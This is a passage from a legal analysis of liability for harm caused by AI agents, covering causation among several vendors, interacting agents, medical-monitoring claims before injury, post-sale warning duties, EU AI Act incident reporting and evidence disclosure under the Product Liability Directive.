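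Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. Engineers might run a repaired version of the agent on the saved inputs and find that it would have booked a patient's scan on time, but they could not be certain how her tumour would have progressed if it had. Statistics are less important when the agent's decision is itself the injury. If an agent wrongly refuses someone a loan, a re-run might show directly that a sound version would have approved the loan.

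## What if several agents or companies could have caused the harm?

In Case A, a single agent postponed every scan, so the patients at least know whose software to blame. If a hospital had used agents from three companies, each company could blame the other two.

Liability depends on how the harm came about. One company's agent may have done all the damage, but no one knows whose agent it was. Several agents may each have added to a single injury, as when a dozen factories pollute one river. Or the harm may arise only from how the agents interact, even though each works properly alone.

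### One of them did it, but nobody knows which

Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men when both fired carelessly in his direction at the same bird, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The men had similar guns and the same shot, so each was equally likely to have hit him, and Summers could not show that either probably had. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so each was liable for all the damage. This rule, called alternative liability, works when every possible culprit was careless and is in court.

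Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriages, and Sindell developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made the drug. Sindell could not find out which one made her mother's pills, and she could not bring them all to court. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court created market share liability by four votes to three. If a claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each must pay the part of her damages that matches its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. The court added in *Brown v Superior Court* (1988) that a company pays only its own share, so the claimant bears the share of any company that has gone out of business.

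New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v Eli Lilly* (1989). It divided liability by national market share and refused to release a company that could prove it had not made the pills in question. On this view, a company pays for the risk it created for the public as a whole. Over thousands of cases, the total it pays should roughly match the harm its own pills did, and releasing it from individual cases would make that total too low.

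European courts decided DES cases without dividing liability by market share. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 1992 that each maker could be liable for a victim's whole loss, and France's highest civil court decided in 2009 that the makers had to prove the pills were not theirs.

### The English exception for asbestos

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), men developed mesothelioma after breathing asbestos dust while working for more than one employer. Scientists could not determine which employer's fibres had caused the cancer, so under the but-for test every employer would have escaped liability. The House of Lords held that a claimant need only show that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk of the disease.

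Four years later, in *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created, measured mainly by the length and intensity of the exposure. Many of the old employers had no money or insurance left, so families stood to lose large parts of their compensation. Parliament reversed the result within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, each responsible employer is liable for the whole loss and can then claim contributions from the others.

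The Act covers only mesothelioma, so *Barker* still matters for other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man had died of lung cancer after ten employers exposed him to asbestos. The six that his family sued accounted for 35.2 per cent of the exposure. The Court of Appeal applied *Fairchild*, but the family received only 35.2 per cent of the damages.

### Three vendors and one lost scan

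Suppose three vendors carelessly build the same fault into their appointment agents. The vendors have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market. Over several years, a patient's bookings pass through all three agents in about those proportions. One agent wrongly cancels a scan, costing her €300,000, but no record shows which one. The smallest vendor is bankrupt and uninsured.

Under the ordinary rule she gets nothing, because even the largest vendor is only 50 per cent likely to be responsible. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the whole sum, and she can collect it from whichever can pay. The defendants then divide the cost among themselves.

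| Rule | Largest vendor pays | Middle vendor pays | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary balance of probabilities | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Joint and several liability | €187,500 | €112,500 | €300,000 |
| Market share liability | €150,000 | €90,000 | €240,000 |
| *Barker* rule, equal risk per booking | €150,000 | €90,000 | €240,000 |

The second row assumes the two solvent vendors split the bankrupt vendor's €60,000 in proportion to their market shares. Under the market share and *Barker* rules, the patient bears that €60,000. Joint and several liability seems fairer to her, since she had no part in choosing the vendors, but it makes a company pay the share of a rival it may never have dealt with. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability for that reason. Since 1986, California has limited each defendant's liability for pain and suffering to its own share of the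 fault, while keeping joint liability for financial losses such as medical bills.

If the largest vendor could prove that its agent was offline on the day of the cancellation, it would owe nothing under *Sindell* but would still owe €150,000 under *Hymowitz*.

The example also assumes that all three agents were faulty. Both of Summers's companions had fired carelessly, every DES maker had sold the same drug, and *Fairchild* applied to employers who had broken their duties. If only one vendor's agent was faulty, the other two vendors did nothing wrong, and these rules give no reason to make them pay. A patient who cannot tell which agent cancelled her scan may also struggle to prove that every vendor's agent was faulty.

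### Are agents alike enough for market shares?

In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that market share liability suits AI, although American courts have been reluctant to use it beyond DES cases. A few large companies dominate the industry, so a claimant could sue most of the market at once. Their models rest on similar algorithms, and some of the harm will appear only after years, as it did with DES. Lior's example is AI-assisted gene editing. She adds that the doctrine would encourage companies to document and track their products. That incentive is much stronger under *Sindell* than under *Hymowitz*, because only *Sindell* lets a company use good records to clear itself.

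The main objection is that agents, unlike DES pills, are not interchangeable. One company's pill was as dangerous as another's, so a company's share of sales was a fair estimate of its share of the harm. In *Skipworth v Lead Industries Association* (1997), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to apply market-share liability to lead paint because lead pigments differed in composition and toxicity, and because the house in question had stood for more than a century while manufacturers entered and left the market.

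Agents can differ by model, version, instructions and the tools they may use. Suppose that tests of the three appointment agents give these results:

| Vendor | Market share | Wrong cancellations per million bookings | Share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50% | 10 | 25% |
| Middle | 30% | 10 | 15% |
| Smallest | 20% | 60 | 60% |

Market share liability would still charge the largest vendor €150,000, twice its share of the expected harm. The *Barker* rule is more accurate because it divides liability in proportion to risk, and it would charge that vendor €75,000 and the middle one €45,000. But the patient would then recover only €120,000, less than under market share liability, because the smallest vendor, which is responsible for most of the risk, is bankrupt. She might even win her case against that vendor on the ordinary balance of probabilities, but it could not pay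 her.

One reply to the objection is that agents built on one shared model may be alike enough. Lior's remark about similar algorithms gives this some support, but similar algorithms can still fail at very different rates. The reply is more convincing if all three vendors used the same version of the same model and the fault lies in the model itself. Engineers could check this by giving the three agents the same bookings and comparing their mistakes. Even if the agents shared a model and its fault, a vendor that made its agent ask a clerk before cancelling anything would have a much safer product than one that did not.

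If the shared model was the faulty component in all three agents, the patient can simply sue its developer, without knowing which vendor's agent handled her scan. The Product Liability Directive allows this because it also covers makers of defective components. Market share liability would therefore matter mainly where the developer is bankrupt or not covered by the law, for example because it released the model as free open-source software outside any business activity.

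### Would *Fairchild* cover an agent?

Mandagere reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests AI's opacity could make it scientifically impossible to show what would have happened without the wrong, which might lead a court to treat causation differently. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce acknowledges that courts have not yet applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, though some lawyers argue that they should.

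A January 2026 High Court decision makes this harder. In *Shaikh Abdul Rehman & Ors v Secretary of State for Health* (Davison, 2026), 23 families sued over relatives who died in care homes during the first wave of Covid-19. They blamed government policies that let people without symptoms enter the homes without 14 days of isolation, and most also blamed the homes. They accepted that they could not show where any infection had come from, so they relied on the increase in risk.

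Master Davison dismissed the Covid claims without a trial. *Fairchild* applies only if proof is inherently impossible for the whole class of claim, and he held that these families simply lacked evidence. He adopted a defence barrister's example that even if cameras had recorded a mesothelioma victim's entire working life, doctors still could not say which fibres caused the cancer. Similar evidence from a care home might well have shown who infected a resident.

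The same reasoning would probably defeat the claim of the patient whose scan was cancelled by one of three agents. Her problem is missing evidence, because a log would have identified the agent. On this approach, an English court would award her nothing. That is harsh if the vendors chose not to keep the log, though courts have other ways to respond to missing records. The decision does not bind higher courts, but for now it is a better guide than the Taskforce's suggestion because it applies the *Fairchild* conditions to actual claims.

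The Taskforce's argument is stronger where even a complete log could not prove causation. Many agents choose their outputs partly at random, so a log of what a faulty agent did cannot show for certain what a sound one would have done. But engineers can run a sound version many times on the same inputs. If it keeps the appointment in 98 runs out of 100, the patient has good evidence that the fault caused her to lose it, and she does not need to rely on *Fairchild*. A result near 50 would leave the cause uncertain, but it would also suggest that the supposedly sound version was not very good.

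*Fairchild* does not help claimants when the other possible causes are of a different kind. Deka Chambers' *Indivisible Injury and the Material Contribution Test* (2023) contrasts *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) with a case in which brick dust was the only candidate cause. In *Wilsher*, a premature baby who received too much oxygen developed an eye condition that might have had any of five causes, and the House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was responsible. Case A's patients face a similar obstacle, because a cancer can reach a late stage even without a postponed scan.

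In *Material Contribution, in fact… where do we stand?*, Scottish barristers Murray and Crawford advise lawyers to plead increased risk only in mesothelioma cases. They cite *Kerr v Midlothian Council* (2024), in which a Scottish judge refused to apply *Fairchild* because nobody had established that asbestos caused the claimant's illness at all. Their advice is slightly too restrictive for England, where *Heneghan* applied the *Fairchild* exception to lung cancer. But *Heneghan* also concerned asbestos, a very different source of harm from appointment software.

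### When everyone contributed to one injury

A different rule applies when each source contributed to the injury. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed a lung disease from silica dust from two kinds of machine. Nobody could have prevented the dust from the pneumatic hammers, but the employer had carelessly let the grinders' extraction system clog. The worker could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinders' dust. The House of Lords held that he only had to prove that this dust had made a material contribution to the disease, meaning more than negligible, and he recovered in full.

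Under *Bonnington*, the claimant must prove that the defendant's wrong helped cause the injury, but under *Fairchild* it is enough that the wrong raised the risk. The Covid families tried both arguments. They said that admitting infectious people to the homes without isolating them had added to the virus in the air, as the grinders in *Bonnington* had added to the dust. Master Davison replied that all the dust in *Bonnington* had helped cause the disease, while the families conceded that they could not show any virus from these new residents had infected their relatives.

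English courts now divide damages only if the injury itself can be divided. Asbestosis gets worse with each exposure, so each employer pays for its part. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), an employer paid 75 per cent of the damages because other employers had also exposed the worker to asbestos. A cardiac arrest cannot be divided, so anyone who materially contributed to it owes the full amount. The Court of Appeal confirmed in *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023) that the *Bonnington* rule on material contribution covers indivisible injuries. Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) calls the rule only a partial exception to the but-for test, because the claimant must first prove that the substance can cause the disease. Holmes lost because the evidence showed that an industrial solvent was a risk factor for Parkinson's disease, but not that the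 solvent could cause the disease.

A defendant can also contribute to harm through delay. In *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), a hospital was slow to scan and operate on a man with appendicitis, and an infection built up while he waited. The Privy Council held the hospital liable because its delay had contributed to the infection that injured him. If two vendors' agents had each delayed his treatment by a few hours, he could have made the same argument against both vendors. The patients in Case A would find this argument harder to make, because each would have to show that the delay worsened her own cancer, not just that it made worsening more likely.

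According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why courts could not use material contribution for harm from AI, and relies on a recent Supreme Court decision that endorsed it as a general principle. That decision is probably *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), about insurance for businesses that closed during the pandemic. The judges imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, yet it makes sense to call each push a cause. A judge in a negligence case could decline to follow *Arch* because it concerned the meaning of insurance contracts. The Court of Appeal has also kept material contribution within narrow limits in negligence, according to LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025).

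*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other using an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. If neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, both plants are causes under the ordinary but-for test, because removing either plant's waste would have kept the river below the threshold. The special rule is needed when there are more polluters than it takes to cause the harm.

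Suppose twelve factories each release 10 units of waste into a river, and the fish in a fish farm die once the river carries 100 units. Removing any one factory would still leave 110 units, enough to kill the fish. Mandagere says the Taskforce's rule applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have occurred without their combined actions. If eight of the factories were careless and four released their waste lawfully, the rule applies, because the 40 units of lawful waste would not have killed the fish. Each careless factory then owes the fish farm its whole loss and can claim contributions from the other seven. If only two were careless, the fish farm gets nothing, because the 100 units of lawful waste would have killed the fish anyway.

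Scottish judges reached a similar conclusion in 1866, when six paper mills were polluting the Duke of Buccleuch's stretch of the river North Esk. As Murray and Crawford recount, each mill blamed the other five, and the court ruled that every mill that had materially contributed to the pollution was liable.

### Harm that arises between agents

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent, from company X, asks company Y's agent how urgent a referral is. Y's agent asks company Z's agent for the patient's history. Because its server is busy, Z's agent returns an empty file, which Y's agent interprets as no history of illness. Y's agent rates the referral as low priority, and X's agent postpones the scan, although all three agents have worked as their manuals describe.

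A claimant can prove causation fairly easily here if records survive, because changing any one of the three agents would have kept the scan on time. It is harder to prove that any agent was defective or any developer careless. If one company runs all the agents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face break-in, the claimant can treat the whole system as that company's responsibility, but if three companies are involved, each can say that its agent worked as designed.

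In a post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Srinivasan argues that existing liability rules assume a single agent with a known developer. In American law, the maker of a sound component is usually not liable for a dangerous finished product unless it took a substantial part in putting the product together. That rule works for cars because the manufacturer chooses the brakes in advance. But a coordinating agent may choose its partners while it is working, so X could say that it never selected Y or Z. Srinivasan adds that California's ban on blaming the AI does not specify which of the three companies loses that defence. Its wording seems to cover all three. The larger gap is that each company can still argue that the other two were at fault.

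Srinivasan offers legislators three ways to divide liability, including joint and several liability and proportional fault. Joint and several liability would protect the patient best, because she could collect full damages from the richest company. It would also give that company a reason to be careful about which outside agents its own agent may use. Lior also favours it where several companies jointly control an agent. Under proportional fault, each company would pay for its share of the blame, but a court could not calculate the shares without a record of the agents' messages to each other, which Srinivasan says most multi-agent systems do not keep.

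The remaining option is a rebuttable presumption that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. This seems most practical when one agent directs the others. The patient would know whom to sue, and X is well placed to test how its agent handles an empty reply and to write contracts with its suppliers. If X could show that Z had promised never to return an empty file, the court could shift the burden to Z. The presumption would work less well where no agent is clearly in charge, such as when two companies' purchasing agents negotiate a delivery.

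The European Union's Product Liability Directive partly answers this question. Under Article 7(2)(d), a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including products connected to it. An agent that fails whenever another agent sends an empty file could therefore be defective even if it works perfectly alone. If X sold the whole system, Article 8 makes X liable for defective components that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. A court could easily find that X allowed Y's agent to be integrated by building an agent that chooses which agents it works with, but no court has decided this yet. If the hospital connected the agents itself, it might count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

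When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the patient hold them jointly and severally liable. If Z were bankrupt, she could still collect the full €300,000 from X. Article 12 does not help a patient who cannot tell which of three vendors' agents cancelled her scan, because it applies only to companies whose liability she has already established. The Dutch rule from the DES case might help her, but no court has decided whether such national rules can support a claim under the new directive.

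A company that has paid can normally recover from the others under Article 14. Article 12(2) makes an exception for small software companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. X cannot recover from such a supplier if X waived that right in their contract. Size is assessed on the day the supplier released the component, so a supplier that has since grown keeps its protection. The patient can still sue the supplier directly despite the waiver.

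The Taskforce is less confident about interacting agents than about most other kinds of harm from AI. According to A&O Shearman, it acknowledges that systems of several agents can behave in unintended and unpredictable ways, and that courts may struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous AI liable unless tort law develops further.

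## Can anyone sue, or must anyone warn, before the injury appears?

Suppose the hospital in Case A discovers the agent's fault in the spring of 2028, two years before the first late-stage cancers. Most of the 10,000 patients are well. A few have small, undetected tumours, and a prompt scan could still save some of them. But a negligence claim requires damage, and most courts do not treat an increased risk of illness as damage.

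### Why courts refuse claims for risk alone

Pleural plaques are patches of thickened tissue on the lining of the lungs. They cause no symptoms and never turn into anything worse, but they show that a person has inhaled asbestos and may later develop a fatal disease. In *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co* (2007), workers with plaques sued their employers for the plaques, the risk of disease and their anxiety about it, taken together. According to lawyersforemployers.ca's *House of Lords in UK Finds Pleural Plaques not Compensable*, ten test claims succeeded at trial in 2005, but the Court of Appeal held that the three together were not an injury because none of them was an injury alone. The House of Lords agreed. A claimant who had become clinically depressed after learning of his plaques also lost, because his employer could not have foreseen such a reaction in a person of ordinary resilience.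 The Scottish Parliament reversed the result for Scotland in 2009, but *Rothwell* remains the law in England.

A physical change without symptoms can count as an injury if it limits what a person can do. In *Dryden v Johnson Matthey* (2018), factory workers had become sensitised to platinum salts. They felt well, but further contact could have caused an allergic reaction, so they had to give up their jobs. The UK Supreme Court held that they had suffered an injury. A patient in Case A who has no tumour has undergone no such change.

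The leading American case on fear of illness is the Supreme Court's *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a railroad pipefitter, had worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day over three years. His experts put his added risk of death at between 1 and 5 per cent. The railroad admitted negligence, but the Court refused to compensate him for his fear of cancer unless he developed symptoms. Justice Breyer doubted that juries could tell a genuine fear from an exaggerated one. Buckley had continued to smoke and had stayed in his job when he could have transferred. Breyer also worried about how many people might sue, since one estimate was that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work.

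Claimants in American federal courts must also have standing, meaning they have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau's software had compared consumers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers and wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches. The bureau sent businesses reports on 1,853 members of the class. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no business received it during the period in question. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this second group could not claim damages for the risk that someone might see the alert. A serious and imminent risk of harm can support a request for a court order to prevent it, but not, by itself, a claim for money.

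If Case B's company found the flaw in 2029, before any attack, its employees would be in much the same position as those 6,332 people. State courts apply their own standing rules and might let the employees' suit proceed, but the employees would still have to prove damage.

### Paying for tests before anyone is ill

A federal appeals court made the best argument for an exception in *Friends for All Children v Lockheed* (1984), a case about orphans who had survived an aircraft accident. The court imagined a careless motorcyclist knocking down a man, who lands on his head. Doctors recommend expensive tests, which find nothing wrong. Most people would expect the motorcyclist to pay for the tests. Lawyers call this remedy medical monitoring.

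In *Ayers v Jackson* (1987), chemicals from a New Jersey township's landfill had leaked into the wells of more than 300 residents. The state's supreme court refused to compensate them for the raised risk, which no expert had measured, but upheld about $8.2 million for regular medical checks. In *Donovan v Philip Morris* (2009), long-term smokers without a lung cancer diagnosis wanted the cigarette company to pay for scans. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed such a claim, but on stricter conditions. Bexis (2023), a defence-side lawyer writing under a pen name, quotes the conditions from both cases.

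| Issue | *Ayers* | *Donovan* |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the body | None required | At least a change below the level of the cell |
| Exposure | Significant exposure to toxic chemicals | Exposure to a hazardous substance through negligence |
| Risk | Serious disease, with evidence of how far the risk has risen | Substantially increased risk of serious disease |
| Benefit of testing | Early diagnosis has value | An effective test exists, and early treatment significantly reduces death or severity |
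| Need | Reasonable and necessary | Reasonably necessary under medical standards, with the cost proved |

American states remain divided over monitoring claims without a present injury. Bexis's survey, which includes decisions up to October 2025, lists twelve states and the District of Columbia as allowing them, 29 states as refusing them, and nine as unclear. It lists Massachusetts as refusing them because *Donovan* requires some change in the body. Schwartz and Appel also oppose these claims in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement* (2024). They report that the drafters of the American Law Institute's new *Restatement* counted sixteen states that appear to allow them. The Institute's members approved the volume, which includes a section on medical monitoring, in May 2025 (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2025).

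Georgia is now better described as undecided, although the survey lists it as a refusal. After a chemical fire in 2024 led to an evacuation order for more than 17,000 people, residents without physical injuries asked for medical monitoring. On 18 August 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court declined to say whether the remedy exists. Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026) explains that claimants must first show a legally recognised injury, which need not be physical.

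### The patients who are still well

In Case A, postponing the scan raised a patient's chance of late-stage cancer by 2033 from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A court could call that increase substantial, because the risk rose by half, or trivial, because 199 of every 200 patients were unaffected. The other medical requirements are easy to meet, since a scan can find the tumour and treatment works better early than late.

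The bigger obstacle is that no toxic substance was involved. Most states that allow monitoring claims developed them for pollution and similar exposures. In *Sinclair v Merck* (2008), New Jersey's supreme court refused to extend *Ayers* to a product liability claim over a drug, so Case A's developer could probably rely on that decision in New Jersey.

Nevada offers these patients a better chance. In *Sadler v PacifiCare* (2014), patients alleged that a health insurer had put them at risk of infection by failing to supervise clinics with unsafe injection practices. The state's supreme court let them seek monitoring in a negligence claim without a present physical injury. As in Case A, the danger came from careless medical care.

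Even in Nevada, the patients would have to identify an extra cost. They were due a follow-up scan anyway, and California courts, for example, award only the cost of monitoring that is additional to or different from what people would otherwise need. The patients would therefore have a weak claim for the price of the postponed scan, but a stronger one for the price of a second scan a year later that doctors recommend only because of the delay. If the hospital offers all these scans free, the patients have little left to claim. A Nevada trial court dismissed a monitoring claim in 2017 for that reason.

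A patient whose tumour grew during the delay has a physical injury, but she needs the scan to find out. *Donovan* would require her to prove a change in her body before anyone had to pay for the test that could reveal it. A delayed appointment leaves no damaged tissue in a healthy patient, whereas after exposure to smoke or chemicals, an expert may be able to point to damaged tissue in everyone exposed. In the mass litigation over recalled breathing machines, for example, claimants without an obvious injury allege "subcellular physical injury", according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania.

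In the European Union, a healthy patient appears to have no claim under the Product Liability Directive, because she has no injury. Her best precedent is *Boston Scientific v AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators decided under the 1985 directive. The Court of Justice held that every device in a group with an abnormal risk of failure could count as defective, even if nobody had shown that the particular device was faulty. The maker had to pay for replacement operations that were necessary to overcome the defect.

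The first part of that ruling would help Case A's patients, because the agent's fault affected the whole group. The second part is harder to use, because surgery intrudes on the body and an ordinary scan hardly does. A patient who needed an extra colonoscopy under sedation would have a somewhat better argument.

### The flaw found before any attack

Suppose Case B's company finds the security flaw in 2029 and pays engineers to repair it. The cost is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from injury or damage to other property. Negligence law generally leaves such losses to contract. In *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1991), a homeowner discovered that his house had dangerously weak foundations and sold it at a loss. The House of Lords rejected his claim against the council that had approved the design. The judges reasoned that an owner who knows of a defect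 can avoid the danger, and the remaining complaint is that the property is worth less. In *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court took a similar view of products that damage only themselves, and most states follow it.

The company could try to avoid the rule by arguing that the agent was the product and that it damaged separate property, the existing payroll system. The developer would reply that the company had hired the agent to write code. That reply seems stronger if the agent built the whole system than if it broke a security check that human programmers had written years earlier.

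Canada's Supreme Court is more generous to owners who act early. In *Winnipeg Condominium v Bird Construction* (1995), a slab of stone fell from the ninth storey of an apartment building without hurting anyone, and the owners replaced the rest of the cladding. The court let them sue the builder for the cost of making the building safe, partly because barring such claims would discourage owners from repairing a danger before it injured someone. But the ruling concerns danger to people and other property, while the harm from a payroll flaw is mainly financial.

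The company's most realistic option is therefore to sue for breach of contract. If the developer broke a promise about the quality or security of its work, the company can ordinarily recover the reasonable cost of repair, up to any cap in the contract.

### Duties after someone discovers the fault

A company that learns of a danger after selling a product may have to warn people even if it made the product carefully. In *Comstock v General Motors* (1959), the carmaker discovered that the power brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair the cars but did not warn the owners. A mechanic forgot that one car had no brakes, and the car crushed a colleague's leg. The Michigan Supreme Court held that General Motors should have warned the owners promptly.

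The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) requires a warning after sale when a reasonable seller would give one. This duty applies if the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk, if it can identify and effectively warn people who are probably unaware of that risk, and if the danger justifies the burden of warning them. Not every state accepts this duty. English negligence law can also require a warning or a recall. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), the manufacturer was liable after a wheel came off a car on a motorway, because it knew of earlier failures and had told its dealers but not the owners.

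These conditions suit hosted agents well, because the developer has a list of current customers and can contact all of them in a day. But the developer in Case A may not know who the patients are, so it should warn the hospital, which does. Repairing the software is not enough, because a silent update in 2028 would stop new postponements but leave the 10,000 patients already affected waiting for scans.

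English hospitals have a separate duty of candour to tell patients about unintended incidents that could lead to significant harm. A patient therefore has a right to the information even though she cannot get compensation under *Rothwell*. But early warnings can be wrong. In May 2018, the British health secretary told Parliament that about 450,000 women had missed their last invitation to breast screening because of a computer error, and that up to 270 might have died early. Officials later reduced both figures sharply. The health service offered catch-up scans without a court order.

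Courts are more reluctant to order recalls or free repairs than to require warnings. Under the 1998 *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a statute or regulator requires the recall, or if the seller starts one and handles it carelessly. In 2008, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected an insurer's claim against the maker of electric nursing beds for the money the insurer had spent making them safer. The court held that the maker had to protect users from danger, but that a warning could be enough.

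The European Union's directive puts pressure on developers differently. Under Article 11(2)(c), a developer that fails to supply a necessary safety update cannot defend itself by showing that the product was sound when released. The directive itself imposes liability only for harm and does not oblige anyone to issue updates. If the developer offers the update and the hospital fails to install it, the recitals indicate that the developer should not be liable for the missing update.

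A developer might still hesitate to act, because Article 7(2)(g) requires courts to consider a recall or other safety intervention when deciding whether a product was defective. Article 7(3) limits this risk by providing that a better version does not by itself prove the old one was defective. American federal courts generally exclude later safety measures as evidence of negligence or a defect. That rule probably gives developers more reason to repair faults quickly, but injured people lose useful evidence.

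### Reporting incidents to regulators

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the national authority. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died.

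Reporting under Article 73 probably has no practical effect until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage. The article belongs to a part of the Act with a general start date of 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. Mahale (2026) explains in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that a regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the first three sections of that chapter to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses.

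The definition of a serious incident is a greater problem for latent harm. It covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health or certain other serious results. In spring 2028, Case A's hospital would know about the missed scans but could not yet point to a cancer that the misses had made worse, so the provider could argue that it had nothing to report. EU medical device law has a better definition because it includes incidents that might lead to serious harm.

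Article 20 of the AI Act would be more useful at that stage because its duties do not depend on an injury. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must correct, disable or recall it and inform deployers. It must also tell the authorities if the system presents a risk. However, these duties are in the postponed part of the Act, and they may not cover Case A at all, since routine appointment booking is not clearly on the high-risk list.

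### Prevention and the money for later victims

Buckley asked for $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200, to pay for check-ups. Justice Breyer compared this with an average settlement of about $12,500 in a large group of claims by people whom asbestos had already injured. He feared that payments to healthy people would leave less for those who became ill. The same concern arose when the American Law Institute drafted its new rule. One motion sought to bar monitoring awards that put compensation for the injured at significant risk, and it appears on a list of motions that the Institute would not reconsider in 2024.

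The answer depends on how much illness the tests prevent. Suppose Case A's developer has €10 million, including insurance, and a court makes it pay for the harm it caused. Scanning all 10,000 patients in 2028 costs €300 per patient, or €3 million in total. Without the scans, the postponements cause 50 extra late-stage cancers, which cost €300,000 each, or €15 million in total.

| Late-stage cancers prevented | Remaining harm | Money left | Share of the harm paid |
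|---|---|---|---|
| No scans | €15 million | €10 million | 67% |
| 5 | €13.5 million | €7 million | 52% |
| 15 | €10.5 million | €7 million | 67% |
| 25 | €7.5 million | €7 million | 93% |

The scans save more than they cost if they prevent more than ten cancers, but people who still become ill are better off only if the scans prevent more than fifteen. Breyer's objection is therefore strong for diseases such as mesothelioma, which doctors cannot treat much better after early detection, but weak for many cancers that a prompt follow-up scan can catch. *Donovan*'s requirement of an effective early treatment separates these cases fairly well, and courts could adopt it without also requiring a change in the body.

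The objection also assumes that people who become ill later will be able to recover damages. In Case A, a court that required a doubled risk would award nothing to any of the 150 cancer patients, so spending money on scans in 2028 would take nothing from them. An early claim avoids that causation problem because each patient only has to prove that the fault created a need for the test. Patients can also bring it while the hospital's records may still exist.

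Claimants who sue early need some protection because courts often allow only one lawsuit over the same wrong. A patient who won the price of a scan in 2028 might lose the right to sue over a cancer in 2031. The *Ayers* court said a later claim for the disease itself could still go ahead. It also recommended that future awards go into a supervised fund that pays only for medical checks. Such a fund would answer Breyer's concern that a lump sum might go to people whose insurers or employers already pay for tests, and his opinion left room for such a limited remedy.

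## Who must prove what when the records are missing?

When doctors find the first of Case A's extra cancers in 2030, the agent's logs from 2027 have been gone for about two years. Deleting them may have been lawful. Companies clear out old data to save money and to leave less for hackers to steal, and European data protection law forbids them to keep personal data longer than necessary. But in nearly every court the person making a claim has to prove it, so the patient loses if the surviving evidence leaves the judge undecided.

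Even after the deletion, the hospital's booking system or a letter the patient kept may still show that her scan moved from March to November 2027. Neither is likely to show whether the agent or a clerk moved it, which version of the software was running, or what the agent had read in her notes. The developer may also have test results and complaints from other hospitals, which the patient has never seen.

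### Access to the defendant's files

Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive lets a claimant obtain a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, if the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. American and English courts already make parties hand over documents that hurt their own case. German courts have traditionally ordered much less disclosure, so the article changes more in Germany.

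Plausibility is a lower standard than proof, and the patient in Case A could probably meet it with her appointment letters, her diagnosis and evidence that other patients of the same hospital had similar delays. The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must consider trade secrets, which it can protect by restricting who sees them. It can also tell the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters if the evidence is millions of lines of machine output. According to the recitals, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling information it already holds. A court could therefore ask the developer for a list of every version that the hospital used in 2027.

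The patient has to start a lawsuit, and risk the legal costs, before she can use Article 9, unless national law offers disclosure before trial. The article also covers only defendants, and a hospital that merely uses the agent is not liable under the directive. A patient who needed the hospital's records would therefore have to rely on national procedure or sue the hospital separately for negligence. If she sues the European importer of an American agent, the importer may have no technical records to disclose.

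Developers can use Article 9 too. A developer that shows it needs evidence to defend itself can obtain the patient's medical records, which may reveal that her tumour was already advanced in 2027.

### When the court presumes a defect

Article 10(1) keeps the ordinary burden of proof on the claimant. The rest of Article 10 eases that burden with rebuttable presumptions, under which the court takes a fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it.

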